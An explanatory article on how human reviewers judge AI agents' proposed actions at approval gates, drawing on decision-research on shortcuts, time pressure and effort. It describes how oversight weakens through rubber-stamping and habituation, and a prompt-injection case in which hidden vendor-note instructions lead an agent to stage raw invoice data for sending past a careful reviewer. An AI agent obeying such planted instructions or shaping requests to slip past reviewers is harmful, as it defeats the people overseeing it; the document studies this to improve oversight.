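# How human review of AI agent actions changes as volume and complexity rise

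## Approval gates and two ways of reviewing an action

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and moving data. Some of these actions can do damage, so many agents have approval gates, which are points where the agent must stop until a person approves or rejects what it proposes to do. That person is the reviewer, and each proposed action or plan they receive is an approval request.

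Approval gates are a form of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system. People monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer or milder. They also note that intervening requires both the control to stop a system and the understanding to know when to stop it. An approval gate gives reviewers that control, because an action they refuse does not run. Reviewers still have to understand when to refuse, and how they reach that understanding may change when requests arrive by the hundred or take real work to judge.

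### From a proposed command to an answer

Programming agents are the clearest example because they work largely through shell commands, lines of text that tell a computer to run a program. Anthropic documents the gate for its programming agent, Claude Code, in detail. When the agent writes a command, the software around the model, which the model does not control, checks it against a list of rules. Some rules block a command outright and others let it through. Commands that only read, such as the one that lists the files in a folder, generally run without a prompt. For most other commands, the software pauses and shows the reviewer a prompt.

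One such prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), and a question about whether to proceed. The reviewer can approve the command once, or reject it with or without giving the agent a reason. The reviewer can also approve it and choose not to be asked again about commands that begin with `npm test`. Claude Code saves that choice as a rule for later sessions in the same project, so the reviewer is also approving future commands that nobody has seen yet. The remaining option approves the command and switches the session to an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the person's place. Anthropic now starts interactive sessions in that mode by default, so a person who reviews Claude Code's requests one at a time has usually chosen to.

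### The two errors

A test of human review has to count both the harmful actions reviewers approve and the good ones they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything never approves anything harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, with 80 volunteers who each judged six malicious and six benign requests. Twenty of them saw a conventional prompt with only a short description of the action. They approved 55.0% of the malicious requests and 91.7% of the benign ones, so their catch rate, the share of harmful actions that reviewers reject or correct, was 45%.

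Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two things that a catch rate mixes together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which AI models did the overseeing, gives definitions that fit a human reviewer equally well. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting. Let H be the share of bad requests that a reviewer rejects and F the share of good requests that the same reviewer rejects, and let z convert a share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

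d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the conventional prompt, H is 0.45 and F is 0.083, which gives a d′ of about 1.26 and a c of about 0.75, a marked lean towards approval. These figures are rough because they pool the decisions of 20 people. If c fell to zero and d′ stayed the same, meaning that these people became warier but no better at telling good requests from bad, they would catch 74% of the unsafe requests but also reject 26% of the good ones. A catch rate can therefore rise or fall because reviewers have become more or less wary, with no change in how well they tell the requests apart.

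### One request, reviewed two ways

The following request is invented, but it follows a case in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A developer tells her agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's files, and it can exist on the developer's own machine, on the server that her team shares, or on both. She does not say which she means. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those whose names match a pattern, and proposes this command under the description "Delete old branches":

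`git push origin --delete checkout-v1 tax-rules`

Git is the program that tracks the project's versions, and "origin" is the team's server. A reviewer can use at least five cues, or pieces of information, to judge the request. The table gives each cue a value (+1 if it favours approval, −1 if it counts against) and a weight for how much it matters to this developer.

| Cue | What she finds if she checks | Value | Weight |
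|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Branches on the shared server, one of them a colleague's | −1 | 3 |
| Reversibility | No other copy turns up | −1 | 3 |
| Fit with the task | She did ask for old branches to go | +1 | 2 |
| Destination of data | Nothing leaves the company's systems | +1 | 2 |
| Privileges | Her ordinary account, no administrator rights | +1 | 1 |

The numbers are made up, but practitioners do report using cues like these. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests. Of these, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 69.2% said they were less likely to grant a request to delete files. Interviewees also considered whether they could reverse an action's effects.

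In compensatory review, the reviewer weighs several cues together, so a good value on one can offset a bad value on another. If the developer reviews the request this way, she multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results: −3 − 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = −1. The total is below zero, so she rejects the command. Suppose she then learns that her colleague keeps a copy of both branches on his laptop. The value for reversibility changes to +1, the total becomes +5, and she approves, although the target is still a shared server. The sum represents how she trades one cue off against another, though nobody does this calculation in their head.

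In a shortcut, or heuristic review, the reviewer decides by a rule that ignores some of the relevant cues or avoids weighing them against each other. Suppose the developer approves any action that matches the task she set. She asked the agent to delete old branches and the description reads "Delete old branches", so she approves it, and her colleague's work is deleted from the server. She would have given the same answer whatever she learned about his laptop, the destination of the data or the account's privileges.

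Other shortcuts give the right answer here. A reviewer who refuses every deletion on a shared server rejects this command, reaching the same decision as the full weighing with much less work. That rule is noncompensatory, meaning that nothing else about a request can make up for failing the test. The same reviewer would therefore refuse the command even after learning about the colleague's copies, and would then be rejecting a good action. Some practitioners have rules like this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never grant an agent root or sudo access, which means administrator control of the machine.

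Some shortcuts, though, are compensatory, meaning that good cues can still offset bad ones. If the developer counts three cues for an action and two against, she approves it. The count is a shortcut because she skips deciding how much each cue matters, and here it leads her to the wrong answer. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, trained people to use six rules, including an equal-weight rule of this kind, and *On the role of recognition in consumer choice* classes the equal-weights strategy as compensatory. An experiment could therefore find reviewers still trading cues off against each other even if they had skipped the harder work of judging how much each cue matters.

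### Volume and complexity

Volume is the number of approval requests a reviewer handles in a given period. Complexity is the number of cues relevant to a request and the work needed to establish them. Volume and complexity both make review harder and often rise together, but they could affect it in different ways.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses reports about agents and users' files, has examples of both high volume and high complexity. Some users turn prompts off altogether and accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. That volume would be a problem even if every request were trivial. The command `python3 setup.py` is a problem of complexity. It looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a reviewer has to read the script to know what the command will do. A reviewer can face either problem without the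 other, with one such command in an afternoon or two hundred requests to rerun the same tests.

Decision researchers have mostly set complexity by the number of options and attributes in a problem. Bettman and colleagues, for example, used two to six options and two to four attributes in problems such as choosing among job candidates with numerical ratings. Subjects could open every rating on a computer. An approval request, by contrast, usually presents a single action to approve or reject, so the number of options hardly varies, and the cues are often outside the prompt. In the branch example, the prompt shows which branches will be deleted but not whether anyone has a copy.

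Hossain and colleagues describe a harder case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is forbidden because of what the agent copied into the file several steps earlier. A reviewer could carefully weigh every cue in the approval prompt and still approve, so this mistake can happen without any change in the reviewer's strategy.

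### What a high approval rate leaves open

Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to rejection, so a reviewer who approves by default is rubber-stamping. A quick, crude check can still count as an examination. For example, a reviewer who spends a second looking for the word "sudo" in each command, and refuses when it appears, is not rubber-stamping. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, and the true share who approve by default may well be higher.

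Approval rates are easier to find than evidence of how carefully reviewers check requests, but they are a poor substitute for it. Suppose that one request in a hundred is harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. The volunteers with the conventional prompt approved 55.0% of harmful requests and 91.7% of harmless ones. Reviewers with those rates would approve about 91% of all requests, less than the perfect reviewer. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, but that figure alone is not enough to tell how carefully anyone reads them.

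Even a full record of who approved what may not reveal the rule behind the answers. If the five cues in the branch example have weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the largest weight exceeds the sum of the others, so the top cue always determines the result. A reviewer who adds up all five cues will therefore give the same answer to every request as one who checks only the top cue.

A strategy switch is a change in the decision rule, as distinct from applying the same rule faster or to fewer cues. If the developer used to weigh five cues and now weighs three at the end of a long day, she is still using her old rule. If she now approves anything that matches her instructions, she has switched. Both changes would weaken her review, but it could also weaken without a strategy switch because she is tired, short of time, or so used to similar prompts that she no longer notices them (habituation). Harmful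 requests may also be so rare that she no longer expects one. Or she may check less because the agent has earned some trust, which could be sensible.

Field data rarely show whether approval rates rise because of habituation, growing trust or a new decision rule. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review code changes written by agents and found that their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes did not get smaller over the period, so easier work is an unlikely cause, but any of the other three would raise approval. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that an individual user's repeated approvals may come from fatigue or delivery pressure, and that a tool should not treat them as a settled preference.

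The question is therefore whether reviewers who weigh several cues when requests are few and simple switch to a different rule as volume or complexity rises, and whether that switch makes them miss more harmful actions than they would from habituation, fatigue and the rarity of such actions alone. Answering it requires process tracing, which records what people look at, in what order and for how long, as well as which button they press.

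## How effort and accuracy govern the choice of strategy

One long-standing explanation of why people switch strategies is that they trade accuracy against effort. Beach and Mitchell (1978), in *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies*, proposed that people look for the strategy that needs the least investment and still gives a satisfactory solution. The choice depends on the problem, the circumstances and the person. If Beach and Mitchell are right, a reviewer who stops weighing every cue could be making a reasonable choice about where to direct effort.

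### Strategy choice as a cost-benefit decision

In this model a strategy can be anything from a formal calculation on paper to a habit or the toss of a coin. Huffman (1978), in *The Effect of Decision Task Characteristics on Decision Behavior*, explains that people compare strategies by their expected net gain, which in simplified notation is:

net gain = P × U − C

P is the probability that the strategy leads to the correct decision, U is the value of being correct, and C is the time, effort and money the strategy takes. U goes up when a decision is important or irreversible, or when the person will have to answer for it. P goes down as problems become less familiar or more complex, although formal strategies generally have a higher P than informal ones. A tight time limit rules out the most demanding strategies, even if one of them would have the largest net gain.

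Some invented numbers show how this could work at an approval gate. Suppose that a reviewer is right 95% of the time if she weighs every cue and 80% of the time if she uses a shortcut, and that the time and effort count as a loss of 3 units for weighing and 1 for the shortcut. If a right answer is worth 10 units, weighing has a net gain of 6.5 and the shortcut 7, so she uses the shortcut. If a right answer is worth 20, the net gains are 16 and 15, so she weighs the cues. Now suppose that a queue builds up. Every minute she spends on one request delays the others, so both losses double. The net gains become 13 and 14, and she goes back to the shortcut, although the request and its stakes are the same.

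The early evidence for the model was mixed. Huffman asked 40 students to read eight business scenarios and rate, on 100-point scales, how much work each decision needed and how appropriate three strategies were. The students thought irreversible decisions needed more effort than reversible ones (66.5 against 59.3), and important decisions more than unimportant ones. But neither reversibility nor importance changed their ratings of the strategies, partly because many students considered a rule of thumb unsuitable for any business decision. A second experiment, with less detailed descriptions and 50 business students, supported the model. Both experiments asked for opinions about hypothetical decisions, and people may choose differently when they have to do the work themselves.

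### Five rules applied to the same options

To go further, researchers needed to measure the effort and accuracy of particular rules. In an example from the training experiment by Bettman and colleagues, someone has to hire one of three candidates, each rated on four attributes. Every attribute has a weight for its importance and a cutoff, the lowest acceptable rating.

| | Leadership | Motivation | Creativity | Experience |
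|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Cutoff | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Candidate A | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Candidate B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Candidate C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Five rules from this literature give three different results:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | Multiply each rating by its weight, add up the products for each candidate, and take the highest total | A, with 112 against 93 and 67 |
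| Equal-weight | Ignore the weights, add up each candidate's ratings, and take the highest total | A, with 25 against 20 and 15 |
| Lexicographic | Take the candidate with the best rating on the most important attribute, and use the next attribute only to break a tie | A, who has the most experience |
| Elimination by aspects | Drop every candidate below the cutoff on the most important attribute, then do the same with the next attribute, until one candidate is left | B |
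| Satisficing | Consider one candidate at a time and take the first who meets every cutoff | Nobody qualifies |

The weighted additive rule applies the full weighing from the branch example to several options instead of one. The other four rules are shortcuts. Elimination by aspects starts with experience, where the cutoff of 6 removes C. A and B both pass on motivation. A's leadership rating of 6 then falls one short of the cutoff, so B gets the job despite being worse than A on the other three attributes. This rule is noncompensatory, like the refusal of every deletion on a shared server.

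### Counting the mental steps

Bettman and colleagues describe every rule as a series of elementary information processes, small mental operations that different rules share. These include reading a piece of information, multiplying a rating by its weight, adding two numbers, comparing two numbers to see which is larger, and eliminating a candidate or an attribute from consideration. Counting the operations gives a measure of effort that works for any rule.

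The weighted additive rule requires eight reads (four weights and four ratings), four products and three additions for each candidate. Three candidates therefore require 24 reads, 12 products and 9 additions, and finding the highest total takes 2 comparisons. Elimination by aspects requires no arithmetic. The user reads the four weights and makes three comparisons to find that experience matters most, then reads the cutoff for experience and checks all three candidates against it. The user then returns to the weights to find the next most important attribute, and repeats the process until only B is left.

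| Operation | Weighted additive | Elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 24 | 19 |
| Products | 12 | 0 |
| Additions | 9 | 0 |
| Comparisons | 2 | 13 |
| Eliminations | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 47 | 36 |

Bettman and colleagues tested whether these counts are related to how long people take and how hard they find the work. Seven people each solved twenty problems with each of six rules. The computer showed a number only if it was the next one the rule required, so the researchers could be fairly sure which operations each person had carried out.

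The operation counts predicted decision times well. When each type of operation had its own estimated duration, the counts explained 84% of the variation in time, compared with 75% for the number of reads alone. They explained less of the variation in felt effort, which people rated after each problem, at 59% compared with 56% for reads alone. Decision time and felt effort were only weakly correlated, at 0.29. If people avoid strategies because they feel hard, the time a strategy takes is only a rough guide to how strongly they will avoid it.

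The estimated durations also show that the totals of 47 and 36 understate the difference between the two rules. A read took about 1.2 seconds, an addition 0.8 and a product 2.2. With these estimates, hiring someone from the table above takes about 63 seconds by the weighted additive rule and 31 by elimination by aspects. The people in the experiment averaged 64.6 seconds when they used the weighted additive rule on problems of this size. (The estimates for comparisons and eliminations are less reliable, because rules that need many of one usually need many of the other.)

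The time difference between the two rules grew with the size of the problem. With four attributes, going from two candidates to six raised the average time for the weighted additive rule from 33 seconds to 155, and for the lexicographic rule from 18 seconds to 47. The lexicographic shortcut therefore saved 15 seconds on the small problem and 108 on the large one, which is why the cost-benefit account predicts more shortcuts as complexity rises.

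People differed in how long each operation took, and accounting for this raised the explained variation to 90% for time and 80% for felt effort. When the seven were free to choose their own strategy, the three who were relatively slow at arithmetic spread their attention less evenly over the candidates and attributes, as people using shortcuts would. That comparison involves very few people, but it suggests that the same load could lead one reviewer to switch strategies and leave another unaffected.

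The other complication is that the size of a problem predicted errors in carrying out a rule better than the operation counts did. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1986) report this in *Cognitive Effort and Decision Making Strategies*, an earlier report on the same experiment, and suspect that the counts leave out mental bookkeeping, such as remembering which candidates are already out. A reviewer who follows an agent through a long task has plenty of this bookkeeping to do.

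The experiment also left out some of the hardest work, because participants were given the rule to use and every weight, cutoff and rating. A reviewer at an approval gate has to decide how much each cue matters, and one "read" may mean opening a script and working out what it does. Weighing every cue probably takes more effort there, relative to a shortcut, than it did in the laboratory.

### How much accuracy a shortcut gives up

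Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, measured accuracy and effort together in a computer simulation, using a method that Johnson and Payne had published in 1985. They programmed ten rules. Besides the five above, these were:

- a rule that compares options in pairs and keeps the one that wins on more attributes;
- a version of the lexicographic rule that treats nearly equal values as tied;
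- two combinations that start with elimination by aspects and finish with another rule;
- random choice.

Each rule solved 200 randomly generated problems in each of 288 conditions, which covered every combination of six factors. The problems had two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes, and the weights were either similar or very unequal. Half of the conditions allowed dominated options, which are no better than some other option on any attribute and worse on at least one. The researchers also tried two cutoff values and limited the number of operations to 50, 100 or 150, or not at all.

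The measure of accuracy compares the option that a rule picks with the best option and with a random pick:

relative accuracy = (V_rule − V_random) / (V_weighted − V_random)

Here V is the weighted total of the chosen option. With no limit, the weighted additive rule scores 1, and random choice scores 0. In the hiring example, a random pick has an average weighted total of 90.7. Elimination by aspects picks B, so it scores (93 − 90.7) / (112 − 90.7), or about 0.11. The lexicographic rule picks A and scores 1.

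These are the results for six of the rules on problems that could include dominated options:

| Rule | Operations, no limit | Accuracy, similar weights | Accuracy, unequal weights | Similar weights, 50 operations | Unequal weights, 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Equal-weight | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
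| Elimination by aspects | 88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Satisficing | 49 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Elimination, then weighted additive | 105 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

With no limit, some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as full weighing and took much less work. When the weights were very unequal, the lexicographic rule kept 90% of the accuracy with under 40% of the operations. When they were similar, the equal-weight rule kept 89% with about half. Each rule did worse in the other setting. The lexicographic rule can go wrong when all the attributes matter because it checks only one, while the equal-weight rule can go wrong when one attribute matters far more than the rest. Someone who wants to be accurate with less work therefore has to switch shortcuts as the problems change.

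Dominated options made some rules look better than they were. When the researchers removed these options, every remaining choice meant giving up something on one attribute to gain on another. The equal-weight rule's score then fell to 0.41 with similar weights and 0.27 with unequal ones, while the lexicographic rule's score hardly changed, at 0.67 and 0.90.

Elimination by aspects averaged about 85 operations over all four kinds of problem, and its accuracy in the tables averaged 0.61. In earlier simulations, a version of the rule that did not start with the most important attribute had an accuracy of only about 0.30, so most of the rule's value came from checking that attribute first.

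### What happens when time runs out

The last two columns of the table show the results under the tightest limit, 50 operations, which represents severe time pressure. Across the four kinds of problem, accuracy averaged 0.23 for the weighted additive rule and 0.56 for elimination by aspects. Payne and colleagues say that elimination by aspects fell from 0.69, but in their tables 0.69 is its average with a limit of 150 operations, and its average with no limit is 0.61. On either figure, elimination by aspects lost little accuracy, while the weighted additive rule lost most of its accuracy.

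The weighted additive rule does badly under a tight limit because it finishes scoring one option before it starts on the next. With eight options and eight attributes, it needs about 400 operations, or some 50 per option, so a limit of 50 operations lets it score roughly one option. Choosing that option is no better than picking at random. Elimination by aspects and the lexicographic rule compare all the options on one attribute first, so they have usually used some information about every option by the time they reach the limit.

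Shortcuts could also score higher under milder time pressure. With a limit of 100 operations and very unequal weights, the lexicographic rule scored 0.90 and the weighted additive rule about 0.80. With the same limit and similar weights, the weighted additive rule still did better, at about 0.80 against 0.70. Whether a person under time pressure should switch to a shortcut depends on both the time available and how unequal the weights are.

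Combining two rules was a good compromise when there was enough time. Eliminating options until three or fewer remained, then weighing those, gave 66% to 84% of full accuracy for about 105 operations. With 50 operations, though, the combination did worse than elimination alone. When a problem started with few options, the combination amounted to full weighing and failed in the same way.

The simulation favoured shortcuts in two ways. The researchers chose cutoffs that had worked well in a pilot run, whereas real people might set theirs badly. The simulated weigher also could not skip the multiplications and score every option roughly, as a person who sees that time is short might. But the simulation also favoured full weighing by treating all operations as equally fast. People take nearly twice as long to multiply as to read a value, so a limit in seconds would probably hurt full weighing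 more than the limit in operations did.

### How people come to choose a strategy

The cost-benefit account doesn't explain how people know how much effort each strategy will take or how well it will work. It also leads to a regress, which *The importance of learning when making inferences* describes. If people choose a strategy by weighing effort against accuracy, they need a strategy for doing that, and then another for choosing that one. Working out the best way to decide could easily take more effort than making the decision.

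Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, avoid the regress by assuming that people learn from results. In their theory of strategy selection learning, a person has an expectancy for each strategy, a number that represents how successful they expect it to be. The probability of using strategy i is its share of the total:

p(i) = q(i) / Σ q(j)

If a reviewer had an expectancy of 30 for weighing all the cues and 10 for a shortcut, they would weigh all the cues 75% of the time. Good results raise the expectancy of the strategy that produced them. In experiments, people who repeatedly chose between investments adapted their strategy within minutes, depending on whether one attribute was enough to identify the better investment.

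Other data fit the idea that people have to discover which strategy works. The paper on learning and inferences reanalyses one experiment in which people did not foresee which strategy would succeed and came to use it only through experience. In another, people adapted slowly when the environment changed. A reviewer might therefore keep using a shortcut for some time after the requests have become more dangerous.

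Learning could also lead reviewers to switch to shortcuts without any rise in load. If nearly all requests are harmless and a reviewer values the time she saves, a quick rule gives her a slightly better result than full weighing on almost every request, so its expectancy grows faster. A wrong approval would correct this only if she found out about the damage, and she may never do so. This is an inference from Rieskamp and Otto's theory, which they did not test on approval gates.

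In their theory, people learn which strategy works best on average in a given environment. *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017) goes further and proposes that people learn to use the features of a particular problem to predict how accurate each strategy will be and how long it will take. They then choose the strategy with the best trade-off. Metareasoning means reasoning about how to reason, and the idea comes from AI research on how a program should decide which computations are worth their time.

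The two theories differ on what a reviewer would do with a mixed stream of requests. If she learns only what works on average, a quick rule she picked up from hundreds of harmless test runs may carry over to a request to delete a database. If she learns to predict from features, she can approve test runs quickly and still slow down for the deletion. The metareasoning model accounts for findings in areas from decision-making to mental arithmetic and captures how flexibly people change strategy between risky choices. The reviewer's predictions will still be poor if dangerous requests look just like the safe ones she has learned from.

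Some apparent switches of strategy may not involve a new decision rule. In *Contingent Decision Behavior*, Payne (1982) compares the cost-benefit account with Kahneman and Tversky's work on framing, which is how the description of a choice affects the answer. Kahneman and Tversky propose that people first edit a problem into a simpler form and then evaluate it in the same way each time. A developer might approve a command described as "Delete old branches" but refuse the same command described as "Delete a colleague's only copy", because she pictured it differently, even though she weighed it in the same way. Payne adds that incentives are less likely to change behaviour on this account than on the cost-benefit one. If reviewers responded to wording but not to higher stakes, that would therefore be evidence for framing.

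### When a busy reviewer should use a shortcut

The simulated weigher left some options unexamined when time was short. An approval request usually has no competing options, so a reviewer who is short of time leaves whole requests unexamined instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 requests are waiting and she has 50 minutes. Weighing every cue takes five minutes per request and catches 90% of the harmful requests it covers. Checking only the most important cue takes 30 seconds and catches 60%. If she weighs every cue, she gets through ten requests, and she catches about 9% of the harmful actions if the other ninety go ahead unread. If she makes the quick check on all 100, she catches 60%. Full weighing is better only if she has time for about 67 requests, which would take more than five and a half hours.

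Switching to a shortcut under load can therefore improve a reviewer's accuracy, and isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. The effort-accuracy account predicts that a reviewer who is adapting to the load will rely on one cue mainly when it matters much more than the others, and will go back to weighing several when the queue shrinks. A reviewer who has stopped caring has no reason to do either. This test is less reliable when reviewers have learned a rule that used to work, because even careful people can be slow to give it up.

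The argument for shortcuts is weaker where a single mistake can be disastrous. Relative accuracy gives partial credit for a second-best option, but approving the deletion of the only copy of someone's work earns none. The simulation also drew its values at random, whereas an attacker can design a request to pass the check that reviewers are most likely to make, as in the invoice case.

The argument also doesn't extend to rubber-stamping, because the shortcuts that worked well under pressure all used some information about the options. Approving by default uses none. It is like random choice, which scored zero for accuracy regardless of how much effort it saved.

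## What information-search experiments found when load increased

Simulations can show which decision rules would work well for people under pressure, but researchers have to observe people to learn whether they use them. People's final answers are poor evidence of which rule they used, because different rules often lead to the same answer. In the 1970s, decision researchers therefore began to record what people looked at before they answered. Most of their experiments involved choices among several options, such as gambles or loan applicants, so some of the results apply to approval requests better than others.

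### How researchers record a search

An information board is a grid with a row for each option and a column for each attribute. Each rating is on a card that the person has to turn over to read, and an experimenter notes the order in which the cards are turned. Payne and colleagues used a computer version called Mouselab, which has closed boxes instead of cards. A box stays open only while the cursor is in it. The program logs the order in which boxes are opened and how long each stays open, to a sixtieth of a second.

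Researchers still use a browser-based version of Mouselab. According to *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, this version produces data comparable to eye tracking, in which a camera follows a person's gaze over a screen where everything is visible.

In a think-aloud protocol, people say what they are thinking as they decide, and researchers sort the remarks into types. A remark such as "that one's too expensive, so it's out" is evidence of how someone uses a fact, which a log of which facts they opened can't provide. But talking may interfere with the decision, and people who describe their reasoning afterwards can forget steps or report some they never took.

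To summarise a search in one number, Payne introduced a pattern index in 1976:

pattern index = (within-option moves − within-attribute moves) / (within-option moves + within-attribute moves)

A within-option move goes between two attributes of the same option, and a within-attribute move goes between two options on the same attribute. The index runs from +1 for someone who reads option by option to −1 for someone who reads attribute by attribute.

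In the hiring example, an employer who weighs everything reads all four ratings for candidate A, then B, then C, making nine within-option moves. Her two jumps to the next candidate's first rating change both the candidate and the attribute, so they don't count, and her index is +1. An employer who eliminates by aspects, and already knows her cutoffs, reads the experience of all three candidates, then the motivation of A and B, then the leadership of those two. If she starts with A each time, she makes four within-attribute moves, and her index is −1.

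The index measures search order, which is only loosely related to whether good cues can offset bad ones. Satisficing, for example, also goes option by option, but it rejects any option that misses a single cutoff. Payne and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly people spread their time. Compensatory rules need about the same amount of information on every option and attribute, while shortcuts such as elimination by aspects use more information on some than on others.

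The shape of the grid also affects the index. From any box in a grid of m options and n attributes, there are n − 1 other boxes in the same option and m − 1 in the same attribute, so opening boxes at random would give an index of about (n − m) / (n + m − 2). With four attributes, that index is +0.5 for two options and −0.4 for eight, so a lower index in a larger problem may reflect only the shape of the grid.

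The index is useless for an approval request that proposes a single action, because every move is within the same option and the index is +1 for careful and careless reviewers alike. A log of a reviewer's clicks or gaze could still provide other measures from these experiments, such as the number of cues opened, the time spent on each, and how unevenly the reviewer spread their attention.

### More options and more attributes

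In a 1976 experiment, Payne recorded what information people looked up and had them think aloud. When people had two options, they weighed the attributes against each other. When they had more, they first used a rule such as elimination by aspects to discard weak options quickly, and some then weighed the few that remained. Payne reports in his 1982 review that more options had this effect on 17 of the 18 people in that experiment, but on only 14 of the 25 in an experiment he published with Braunstein in 1978. People in both experiments also differed greatly in whether they searched by option or by attribute.

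Olshavsky tested the idea again in 1979, varying the number of options and attributes. More options again led people to use shortcuts.

More attributes did not have the same effect. Payne found no evidence that they changed the rule people used. Olshavsky also found no change of rule, but people became more selective about which attributes they looked at. This result is closer to what happens at an approval gate, where a complex request usually has more cues rather than more options. If it carries over, a reviewer whose requests grow from five relevant cues to fifteen will skip more of them while still weighing the ones she reads. She could then miss the cue that should have stopped her from approving the request, even though her strategy hasn't changed.

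Other experiments in Payne's review suggest she might not notice the problem. As people received more information about each option, their choices became worse and more variable, but their confidence rose.

These experiments gave people the attributes and one rating for each, so they tested only one part of complexity, the number of attributes, and not the work of establishing them.

Most participants in this early research were consumers making buying decisions, and professionals might have had settled methods that did not depend on the size of the problem. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior* tested this possibility with eleven experienced bank loan officers, who chose among companies applying for loans. The researchers used information boards and think-aloud protocols.

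The officers behaved much like the consumers. As the task grew, they used noncompensatory strategies more, such as dropping an applicant who fell short on one criterion. When the applicants had similar profiles, the officers used compensatory strategies more. When both task size and similarity varied, they seemed to respond to them one at a time.

Eleven people are too few to show how common this is among professionals, but the study makes it unlikely that experience alone prevents shortcuts. The result about similar applicants doesn't imply that reviewers will look more carefully at a stream of similar approval requests. The officers were comparing applicants to find the best, whereas a reviewer decides on each request separately and may have stopped noticing the differences.

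### The experiments with a time limit

When Payne wrote his review, researchers knew that time pressure changed which facts people relied on, but not whether it changed their decision rule. Wright (1974) had found that people gave more weight to negative information when short of time. Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) found that people choosing between two gambles took fewer risks under high time pressure and spent more time looking at what they could lose. Reviewers facing a queue might likewise become warier, or they might become more lenient if they saw a delay to the work as the loss to avoid.

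People who are short of time may process the same information faster (acceleration), concentrate on the most important information (filtering), or switch strategies. Most earlier studies had compared only the information people received with the choices they made, which is not enough to identify a switch in strategy.

In an experiment by Payne and colleagues, sixteen students at Duke University each made 40 choices among four gambles. Every gamble had four possible outcomes, with payoffs from one cent to $9.99. The probabilities of the four outcomes were the same for all the gambles on the screen, so they had the same role as the weights in the hiring example. The probabilities were similar in half of the problems, such as 22%, 26%, 24% and 28%, and very unequal in the other half, such as 3%, 2%, 9% and 86%.

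The students solved half of the problems with no time limit and half with a 15-second limit, with all conditions in random order. In pilot runs, people with no limit had taken about 50 seconds. A clock on the screen gradually disappeared, and after a beep the student could open no more boxes and had to choose. At the end, the experimenters picked one problem at random, played the gamble the student had chosen, and paid the winnings.

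In a second experiment, ten other students solved the same kinds of problems with a 25-second limit. The table shows the results of both experiments. Relative accuracy is scored as in the simulation, where 1 means choosing the best option and 0 means doing as well as a random pick.

| Measure | 16 students, no limit | 16 students, 15 seconds | 10 students, no limit | 10 students, 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
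| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Total time looking at boxes (seconds) | 25.7 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 12.8 |
| Time per box (seconds) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Pattern index | −0.22 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Relative accuracy, first half | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Relative accuracy, second half | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

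(For the ten students, the index and the accuracy scores are simple averages over the two kinds of problem.)

The evidence for acceleration is strong. With a 15-second limit, students spent about a quarter less time on each box and opened boxes fewer than half as many times as they did without one. They reopened some of the 20 boxes on the screen when they had no limit, but left at least three unopened per problem, on average, when they had one.

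The evidence for filtering is weaker. The share of time students spent on the most likely outcome rose by three percentage points, and the share they spent on the probabilities rose from 25% to 29%. Both increases were statistically significant but small.

The evidence for a strategy switch is the weakest. The index moved from −0.22 to −0.28 (p just under 0.06), which means that within-attribute moves rose from about 61% to about 64% of the moves included in the index. Students also spread their time less evenly over the attributes, which Payne and colleagues take as another sign of a switch. But filtering would have the same effect, because someone who concentrates on the most important attribute spends less time on the rest.

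Even these p-values are probably too low, because the tests treated the 640 choices as independent although they came from only 16 people. Payne and colleagues describe "clear changes" in strategy in one place, but "slightly more attribute-based processing" in their general discussion.

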